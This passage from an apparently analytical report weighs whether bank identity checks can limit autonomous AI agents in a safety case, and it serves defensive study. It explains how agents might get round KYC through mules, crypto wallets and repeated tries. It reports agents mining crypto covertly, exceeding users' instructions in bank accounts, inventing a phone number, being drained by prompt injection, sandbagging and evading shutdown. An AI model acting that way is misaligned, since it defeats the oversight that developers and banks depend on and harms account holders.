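According to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents*, Coinbase keeps the wallets' keys in protected hardware that the language model can't reach, lets users cap spending by session and by transaction, and screens transactions. According to an article carried by Binance, users sign in with a code sent by email and can export their keys. Control of an email inbox is a much weaker link to a person than a passport. Circle's *Agent Wallets* describes a similar product in which the user sets spending rules and Circle screens transfers against sanctions lists. Circle can't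 move the funds without the user's authorisation.

All of these controls are built into products that agents don't have to use. Marino and Juels point out that agents could in principle write their own tools for using a blockchain, the shared ledger that records crypto payments. A wallet made that way would have no spending cap and no company behind it.

| Route | Whose identity is checked | Who can stop a payment | Where a verified name appears |
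|---|---|---|---|
| Meow business account | The human applicant's | The owner, Meow and the bank | Before the account opens |
| Anchorage Digital account | That of the person or business behind the agent | The customer and the bank | Before the account opens |
| Coinbase or Circle agent wallet | Nobody's, to create the wallet | The user, through spending limits, and the company, through screening | When someone changes the crypto into ordinary money |
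| Wallet from a self-made key | Nobody's | Only the issuer of a stablecoin, by freezing it | When someone changes the crypto into ordinary money |

The last column gives the main reason to think that identity checks still limit agents with wallets. Exchanges that turn crypto into dollars have to identify their customers, as do companies that hold customers' keys for them, so an agent that needs dollars in a bank account faces the four questions again. Stablecoin issuers can also freeze coins at specific addresses. Marino and Juels call these controls real but leaky, because some exchanges enforce the rules poorly and launderers still use stablecoins despite the freezes.

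However, an agent may not need ordinary money. A company that rents out computing power could accept stablecoins and exchange them for dollars under its own verified name. The exchange would then have identified the company but not the agent, which appears on the ledger only as an address.

So far agents buy little this way. Anchorage Digital cites an estimate of about 176 million agent payments in a year, worth a little over $73 million, mostly for things like data and computing. It gives an average payment of 31 cents, although its totals imply about 41. The Miami Herald repeats a figure of more than $600 million for a single payment protocol by early 2026, eight times as much, so the two figures must have been calculated very differently. Even the higher figure is less than the Treasury's estimate of what North Korea's remote workers earned in 2024. McCauley himself told The Block that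 the wider economy has not fully moved to crypto.

Wallets also start empty, and owners fund most of them. Marino and Juels describe an exception, Terminal of Truths, an agent that promoted a joke token in its wallet until the holding was worth more than $1 million. They think safety testing should count access to crypto as a dangerous capability, because crypto is so easy to exchange for goods and services. They concede the main objections, that the ledger is public and that people often lose their anonymity when they cash out.

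### How an agent differs from a human fraudster

AI agents have no relatives or old friends to recruit as mules. Most of the requests in the Home Office's survey of British mules came from friends, relatives or partners, but these included people whom the mule knew only online. An agent could pose as one of these online contacts, and might be good at it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

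But unlike donating, lending out a bank account is a crime, so people may be far more likely to refuse, whoever asks. The finding is still worrying because the Ipsos poll showed that many people don't know it is a crime.

An AI agent's ability to hold hundreds of conversations at once may matter more than its persuasiveness, because a gang's main burden is managing its account holders. But the gang would still need just as many account holders, and any of them might talk to the police. If one model writes all the messages, they may also be similar enough for a platform to link them.

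The threat of prison doesn't deter AI agents, and it hasn't much deterred the people who run North Korea's schemes, because most of them are beyond the reach of law enforcement. It does deter helpers, and people who help an AI agent would face the same sentences as those who help human fraudsters.

Marino and Juels suggest that smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that release a payment once a condition is met, could replace trust between an agent and its collaborators. That would reassure a helper who doubts that a stranger will pay, but it would not stop a mule from keeping money they have already received, which is the controller's usual problem.

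Agents have also lost money in ways that a competent fraudster would not. Marino and Juels report that one agent tried to tip someone about $100 in tokens but sent $450,000 worth. Another sent about $100,000 in crypto to an attacker who had injected commands into it. Newer models may well be more careful, but an agent that strangers can trick into giving away its funds would be bad at managing money mules.

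The biggest advantage defenders have against AI agents, compared with human gangs, is that an agent runs on somebody's computers. A developer that monitors its agent can often read all of the agent's messages and switch it off. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, discovered that an agent they were developing had opened covert network connections, without being told to, in order to mine crypto, which means earning coins by doing calculations for a blockchain. Mining needs no customer account, so no bank would have had the chance to refuse the agent.

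That protection depends on the developer being attentive and honest. It is absent when a criminal runs a freely downloadable model on their own machines, and the bank then faces a human controller with better software.

### Marketplaces where agents hire people

An agent that lacks associates can advertise for them. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets software post jobs, choose workers and arrange payment. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cited the platform's own count of more than 776,000 in July.

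Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job listings visible on February 20. Of these, 99 were posted through the site's interfaces for software. That doesn't prove an AI wrote them, since a person can use the same interfaces. But some accounts posted too quickly for someone typing by hand, including one that posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Many of the jobs were harmless or just odd, such as designing the shell for a robot companion.

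The researchers sorted the abusive listings into six groups. Eight listings were for accounts that workers would create for the poster, mostly with email and phone services. Four were for someone to pose as another person professionally, in one case through job interviews and daily meetings. Five, all posted through the software interfaces, offered payment to people who signed up to crypto or other financial platforms and completed the KYC check.

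Of everything in the study, those five come closest to software paying people to pass identity checks. Mehta and Deshkumar classify them as fraud on sign-up bonuses, which doesn't require the poster to control the account afterwards. They report direct evidence of human abusers using the site's automation, but only suggestive evidence of agents exceeding what their owners wanted. Their totals are a little uncertain, because their six groups contain 35 listings but they count 51 abusive ones in their test of screening rules.

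Workers can't tell who is hiring them. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through software. A worker who passed a KYC check for an agent would be like the British mules who believed they had found a job.

However, posters filled under 1% of the places on offer, and an even smaller share of those listed through software. The typical listing drew 29 applications, so there were plenty of willing workers. One of the researchers completed a small task and received nothing, and an Ars Technica reporter "didn't make a single cent", according to the full title of *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). These results come from the site's first weeks and may reflect how new the business was more than what agents can do. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 listings with one false alarm, so the site could remove the crudest requests,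 although posters could learn to reword them.

### Know your agent

Some regulators and companies want to give agents their own identities. In its note, the IMF asks regulators to consider moving from know-your-customer to "know-your-agent" rules, which would give every financial bot a verifiable identity linked to a legal entity. According to Anchorage Digital, the World Economic Forum had set out a scheme in January 2026 to establish an agent's identity, tie it to a responsible person or organisation, confirm what the agent may do, and monitor it. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* compares these proposals with work at the American standards agency NIST. Visa and Mastercard are building their own versions, and FinTech Weekly reports that BNB Chain, a blockchain network, has adopted a standard with public registers of agents' identities and reputations.

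Software is hard to identify because anyone can copy it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent has no body or legal standing to attach a name to, and proposes four layers of identification instead. A fingerprint of the model shows which software it is, and a record of its performance helps reveal whether someone has swapped in a different model. A cryptographic key lets the agent prove that it is the one registered, and a signed, time-limited delegation names the human who answers for it. The paper proves that the design resists certain attacks under stated assumptions, but this doesn't show how it would perform in a bank.

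Incode's *What the IMF Got Right About Know Your Agent* objects that the standards the IMF favours verify the agent and its mandate but not the human behind them. Incode sells identity checks on humans, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the gap is real. A person could register an agent honestly and then let somebody else direct it, as people already do with bank accounts.

Registration has a more basic weakness as a limit on misbehaving agents, because it identifies only the agents whose owners register them. An agent acting on its own could leave its credential unused and log in to a mule's account as though it were the mule. To prevent this, banks and shops would have to recognise software and refuse it if it lacked a credential. The schemes should work better on an agent that goes wrong after being registered, since the bank could revoke its permissions and call its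 owner.

The IMF also recommends human approval for large or risky payments and "kill switches" that interrupt an agent's payments before they become final. It recommends spreading the switches across the payment system, because a single central switch could fail or be compromised by an attacker. It warns that human approval alone is not enough, particularly when many things go wrong at once.

### Laws against AI holding money

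American law does not treat AI systems as persons, so they cannot own anything. Since 2022, lawmakers in 12 states have proposed bills to keep it that way, and four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Tennessee's governor signed the newest in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

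Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after April 21 and does not show it as law. According to a summary on BillTrack50, the bill would not change the legal status of corporations.

Two other bills would go further and mention money or property directly. Missouri's would stop an AI system from being the "owner, controller, or holder of title" of any property, including financial accounts, and from serving as a company's officer or director, according to a summary from the Missouri House of Representatives. The Regulatory Review listed it as pending in June. Ohio's would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker (2025), *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. The Ohio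 House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page showed it still in committee in the spring. In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

AI Frontiers expects the enacted laws to have little immediate effect, since they mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future. They do even less about an agent that directs an account in a human's name. AI Frontiers says they also don't address whether software may run a company, which is itself a legal person. On paper, Missouri's word "controller" does cover software that runs a company. Read literally, it might even apply to Meow's customers, if a court decided that an agent with spending permission controls the account. But banks cannot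 see who controls an account, and a ban wouldn't help them see it.

AI Frontiers also cites an argument against such bans by the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who say that an advanced AI able to own property could be held accountable for what it does, since it would have something to lose. The article concedes that property rights might help a rogue agent accumulate wealth, and suggests that a narrow ban on AI access to bank accounts would address that worry better than a broad ban on AI personhood. In *The Rights Monster*, a working paper, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) call personhood for current AI systems unjustified and disastrous, and recommend control by natural persons, among other measures.

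Making humans liable may do more to limit agents' spending than denying rights to software. Since January 2026, California has barred people who develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously, according to Anchorage Digital. An owner there who switches off payment approvals can still be sued for what the agent buys.

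## What the controls can and cannot support in a safety case

A developer that wanted to cite banks' identity checks as evidence that its agent is safe would first have to spell out the argument. In its simplest form, it has four premises:

1. Serious harm needs money.
2. Money needs an account.
3. An account needs a verified identity.
4. The AI system cannot obtain a verified identity.

If all four are true, it seems to follow that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

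### Which premises the fraud record touches

The evidence on fraud has no bearing on the premise that serious harm needs money. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, gives some reasons to doubt that premise. An agent may not have to pay for computing power. It could break into someone else's machines or hide its use of the computing power it already has, and if a company has deployed it, the company pays the bills. The premise may still hold for some harms, but a developer would have to show that for each one.

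The fraud record also provides little evidence about whether an agent needs an account to use money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that pay for their own upkeep, assumes they would use cryptocurrency, which some suppliers of computing already accept. If a developer counts a crypto wallet as an account, they can no longer claim that every account needs a verified identity.

That premise is true for bank accounts, though American law requires only that the bank form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's identity. But the premise does not settle whose identity the bank verifies when an AI agent controls the account. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of AI agents in commerce, points out that current KYC and AML frameworks assume a human account holder, so it is unclear who the customer is in that case.

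The fraud record matters most for the claim that the AI system cannot obtain a verified identity. The system has no verified identity of its own, but the safety case also depends on it being unable to use somebody else's account. Fraudsters' use of mules, rented accounts and front companies is evidence that it could.

In October 2026, American banks reported finding unvetted AI agents in customers' accounts (Hale, 2026, *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*). Some of the agents appeared to go beyond their users' instructions (International Business Times, 2026, *AI Agents Are Accessing U.S. Bank Accounts Without Their Approval*). The agents seem to have been customers' own assistants, so nobody had to fool an identity check. The banks had verified the account holders, but not the software operating the accounts.

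### Inability, control or assumption

The claim about banks also fits an inability argument poorly. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires such an argument to hold in any realistic setting, even if the system were running on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. If the system could cause harm but restrictions prevent it, the developer has to make a "control argument" instead. The paper compares the AI system to a robber who can't steal a diamond, either because he is an infant (inability) or because he is in jail (control).

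A bank's refusal is closer to the jail, since an agent that no bank will accept may still be capable of running an account. But Clymer and colleagues mean measures that the developer puts in place and can therefore test and repair. Thousands of banks run the identity checks for their own reasons, and the developer cannot inspect or improve them. The claim that banks will refuse the agent fits better among what Clymer and colleagues call deployment assumptions, which are statements about the system's surroundings that the developer has to justify before the main argument starts. One example is that companies allowed to modify the model will obey the terms of service.

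A developer could easily skip that step here, because the rules exist and banks have extensive documentation of them. TD Bank's programme was also adequate on paper. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what people had already decided. The paper makes a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not just because the test flights didn't crash. A developer that relies on banks' checks has not made such decisions itself.

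The usual remedy is to list what could go wrong before arguing that it won't. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) found that an inability argument about scheming, an AI system's covert pursuit of its own goals, had skipped this step. The full safety case made up for this by setting out the risk pathways and adding controls for them. For bank accounts, the list would include invented customers, stolen identities, borrowed accounts and companies, crypto wallets, and the account of the agent's own user.

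Clymer and colleagues also propose that independent experts write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that Britain's Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Whoever is right, an expert writing the case against relying on banks' checks could take most of it from reports by police and regulators.

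### Average losses and the worst case

A bank judges its checks mainly by their effect on losses. If it receives 10,000 fraudulent applications a year and each has a 1% chance of success, it opens about 100 fraudulent accounts instead of 10,000, which most banks would consider an excellent result.

A safety case has to consider an applicant that keeps trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1%, the chance is about 3% after three tries and about 95% after 300.

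| Chance that a single try succeeds | 3 tries | 30 tries | 300 tries | 3,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

Making the check ten times stricter has the same effect as allowing a tenth as many tries. This works well against a human fraudster, who has to spend time on each application, but it is much less reassuring against software that can fill in forms all night. The number of tries also has to include those made by every copy of the system. Clymer and colleagues assess everything a developer deploys, which can mean millions of copies, over the whole period the safety case covers.

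They give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over that period. To meet this target on their own against 300 tries, banks' checks could let through only about one in 300,000. One of the better document checks in the Department of Homeland Security's trial accepted nearly 5.7% of fakes.

A sensible developer would not ask the banks to meet the target alone, because getting an account is only one step in a harmful plan. Suppose the rest of the plan has a 1% chance of working. If the agent has a 3% chance of getting an account, the overall risk is 0.03%. If it can make 300 tries, the overall risk is 0.95%, so the banks barely reduce it.

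Banks do better against a plan that needs many accounts. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of getting ten or more accounts is only about 0.1% with 300 tries, but better than even with 1,000.

The applicant also chooses where to apply, so the relevant *p* is that of the firm with the weakest checks among those the applicant can reach. An average across all banks would hide weak points like the Indian branches that did not properly apply the KYC rules. A bank that tightens its checks reduces its own losses but does little to limit the worst case if applicants can easily go to a laxer competitor.

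### Why real tries are not independent

The formula assumes that neither the applicant nor the banks learn anything from one refusal that affects the next try. Suppose instead that the success rate is 1% because one forgery method in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. An applicant who repeats the same method 300 times still has only a 1% chance of success, while one who switches to a new, randomly chosen method each time has about a 95% chance, as the formula predicts. Real attempts are somewhere in between.

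Real attempts are likely to fail together because firms that use the same checking software tend to reject the same forgery, and shared fraud records or a repeated device can give an applicant away. A burst of suspicious applications can also prompt staff to tighten the rules, which lowers every later applicant's chance of passing. The 95% figure is therefore too high for an applicant who sticks to one method.

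But an applicant can learn from refusals, which is why the Social Security Administration at first declined to tell firms which detail had failed to match. If each refusal makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success can be higher than the formula gives.

Linked tries also tend to succeed together. In the example of the hundred forgery methods, an applicant who repeats one method 300 times has a 1% chance of getting 300 accounts. With 300 independent tries, the chance of getting ten or more was only 0.1%. Linked tries therefore make a first account less likely but can make many accounts more likely, which weakens a safety case that relies on the agent needing many.

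A developer cannot measure most of this from outside the banks, but it can limit how many attempts its own agents make. It should also notice an agent filling in account applications long before the agent has completed 300 of them.

### Fraud statistics count people

Nearly all the evidence on fraud is about humans, so it shows that people can pass the checks but does not show that a given model can. GAO's investigators won approval for nearly all their invented applicants, but they were professionals who could make counterfeit documents and talk to brokers by phone.

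The most direct evidence about models comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves across the internet, including passing KYC checks. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power.

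The score combines different skills, so a model could in principle reach 60% and still fail every identity check. The tasks are also simplified, and the institute warns that success on them does not guarantee success in a real setting. On the other hand, these scores are more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

Bollinger and colleagues describe a real-world experiment in which researchers from Princeton and other institutions had an agent build an app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded for about $1,000, with one human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. It invented a phone number instead of asking its operators for the real one, and the researchers found out only when they read the logs afterwards. An app store's requirements are far easier to meet than a bank's, but the episode weakens any assumption that an agent will fill in a form truthfully.

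Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the quality of 19 studies of dangerous AI properties. They call the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the two studies they assessed conflict. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the laboratory. They caution that a weak rating reflects the limits of the tests and does not mean the risk is low, and that the systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier.

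The public evidence doesn't establish that any particular model could open a bank account by deception, but a developer making a safety case has to show that its model could not. Because some fraudsters get past the identity checks, the developer can't argue that the checks stop everybody, so it needs evidence about its own model.

### Missing attempts

A large number of frauds does not show that the checks usually fail, because the failure rate also depends on how many attempts criminals made. If they opened 1,000 accounts in 1,010 attempts, the checks were nearly useless, but if they made a million attempts, the checks stopped 99.9% of them. Published statistics such as Cifas's rarely show how many attempts there were.

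GAO and the Department of Homeland Security counted attempts, which makes their tests more informative than much larger datasets. But neither tested a bank's whole process, and nobody has published a failure rate for banks that could be used as *p* in the formula.

This gap hurts the developer more than its critics, because the developer has to show that *p* is very low, while a critic only has to point out that its value is unknown.

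### What the controls can claim

The controls support more modest claims much better. Marino and Juels describe banks as a "chokepoint" where firms or governments can monitor transactions, halt them or freeze accounts. They add that institutions can often reverse ordinary payments, while crypto payments are generally final.

In a safety case, the controls could support claims about five effects:

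- **Friction.** A verified holder's account costs hundreds of dollars and takes effort to obtain.
- **Delay.** Synthetic identities take a long time to build, and some banks hold back payments to new recipients.
- **Records.** Payments leave a trail, usually with a name on it.
- **Freezing.** The authorities can freeze a good share of stolen money if someone reports the theft quickly.
- **Helpers who may inform.** A mule or front-company owner can confess, and has a home that police can search.

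Most of these effects come after an account is open, and some only after the money has gone. They would support a claim that an agent using bank accounts over several months would probably leave a trail to a person whom police could question, but not a claim that the agent cannot make a payment. If a single payment could set a harm in motion, the trail would help investigators afterwards but might not prevent the harm.

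### When the controls count as a layer

The controls can still be useful as one of several layers of protection if the developer supplies the safeguards that banks cannot. Most obviously, the developer needs to close the routes that avoid the banks' checks. An agent with access to a crypto wallet does not need a bank. An agent with lawful access to its user's account has no check to pass, so its spending limit has to restrain it instead. The same applies to products such as the Ant International business account described in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026), which agents can use under set permissions.

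When a bank holds a payment for two days, the delay helps only if the developer reviews the agent's activity in that time and can switch the agent off. The model must therefore run on machines that the developer controls. Clymer and colleagues make secure model weights, the files that contain the trained model, a precondition for any control argument.

The developer's monitoring and the bank's should also not fail for the same reason. If the agent can read and answer the text messages its user gets to approve payments, the bank's check and the user's approval are a single layer of protection. If the developer's monitor and the bank's analyst both rely on the agent's own explanation of a payment, a convincing false explanation will get past both.

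The safety case also has to change when banking rules or payment systems do. American regulators have proposed several changes this year, and instant payments leave less time to stop a theft once a country adopts them. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and withdraw approval if it doesn't.

Know-your-agent schemes could strengthen the banks' layer if banks could also recognise agents that pose as their users. Hong Kong is starting to test these schemes, according to PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026).

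These conditions are hardest to meet when an agent has escaped its developer, the case that worries safety researchers most. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, and places this "at the edge of what deployment-side governance can address". Banks would then be among the few parties still able to refuse the agent something. But no developer would be watching during the delay or limiting the number of tries, and bank staff might not know to look for anything unusual. Bollinger and colleagues warn that an agent's financial traces are hard to tell apart from ordinary automated traffic. The banks' controls would still make society better off, but a developer could not promise much based on them.

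### Tests that would justify more

A developer that wanted to claim more could ask banks for permission to test their identity checks. Its agent could apply for accounts in invented names through each bank's real onboarding process, while testers counted every attempt and success. Firms with weaker checks would have to take part too, which may be difficult to arrange because they have the most to lose from the results.

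By this formula, if the true chance of success were 1%, 300 independent tries would produce at least one success about 95% of the time, so 300 refusals in a row would be good evidence that the chance is below 1%. Showing in the same way that it is below one in 300,000 would take about 900,000 refusals in a row. Testing alone can therefore support a claim about a layer, but hardly one about the worst case. To support a worst-case claim, the bank would need a check that the agent could not pass, and a known reason why. One example is requiring a person to present a genuine passport chip in a branch.

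The developer would also have to show that the model was really trying. Clymer and colleagues propose "proxy tasks", safe stand-ins for a dangerous activity, which the model should fail even after developers have trained it to succeed at them. One example is setting up an account on an online marketplace for small jobs. For a margin of safety, they also want the model to fail at clearly easier versions of the task. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models can deliberately underperform when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests for signs of models doing so unprompted and found none, though it says its methods could have missed some.

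Many developers could add these tasks to tests they already run. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reports that twelve companies have published safety policies. The policies METR first studied all use capability thresholds, and autonomous replication is among the examples.

A test of control would have to start with an account that is already open. Consenting customers could hand their accounts to an agent, and the bank's staff would try to find those accounts without being told which they were. The test would measure how many they found and how long it took. Banks have evidently detected some agents already, but they don't know how many they have missed.

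The route through money mules is the hardest to test. A realistic trial would have an AI system ask unsuspecting people to commit a crime, which no responsible researcher would do. Volunteers who know about the experiment would behave differently from a lonely person who thinks a friend is asking for help. Uuk and colleagues expect similar limits on testing for the most dangerous properties, and they caution against taking missing evidence as a sign that the capability is absent. Until there is an acceptable way to test this route, a developer's safety case should assume that it is open.
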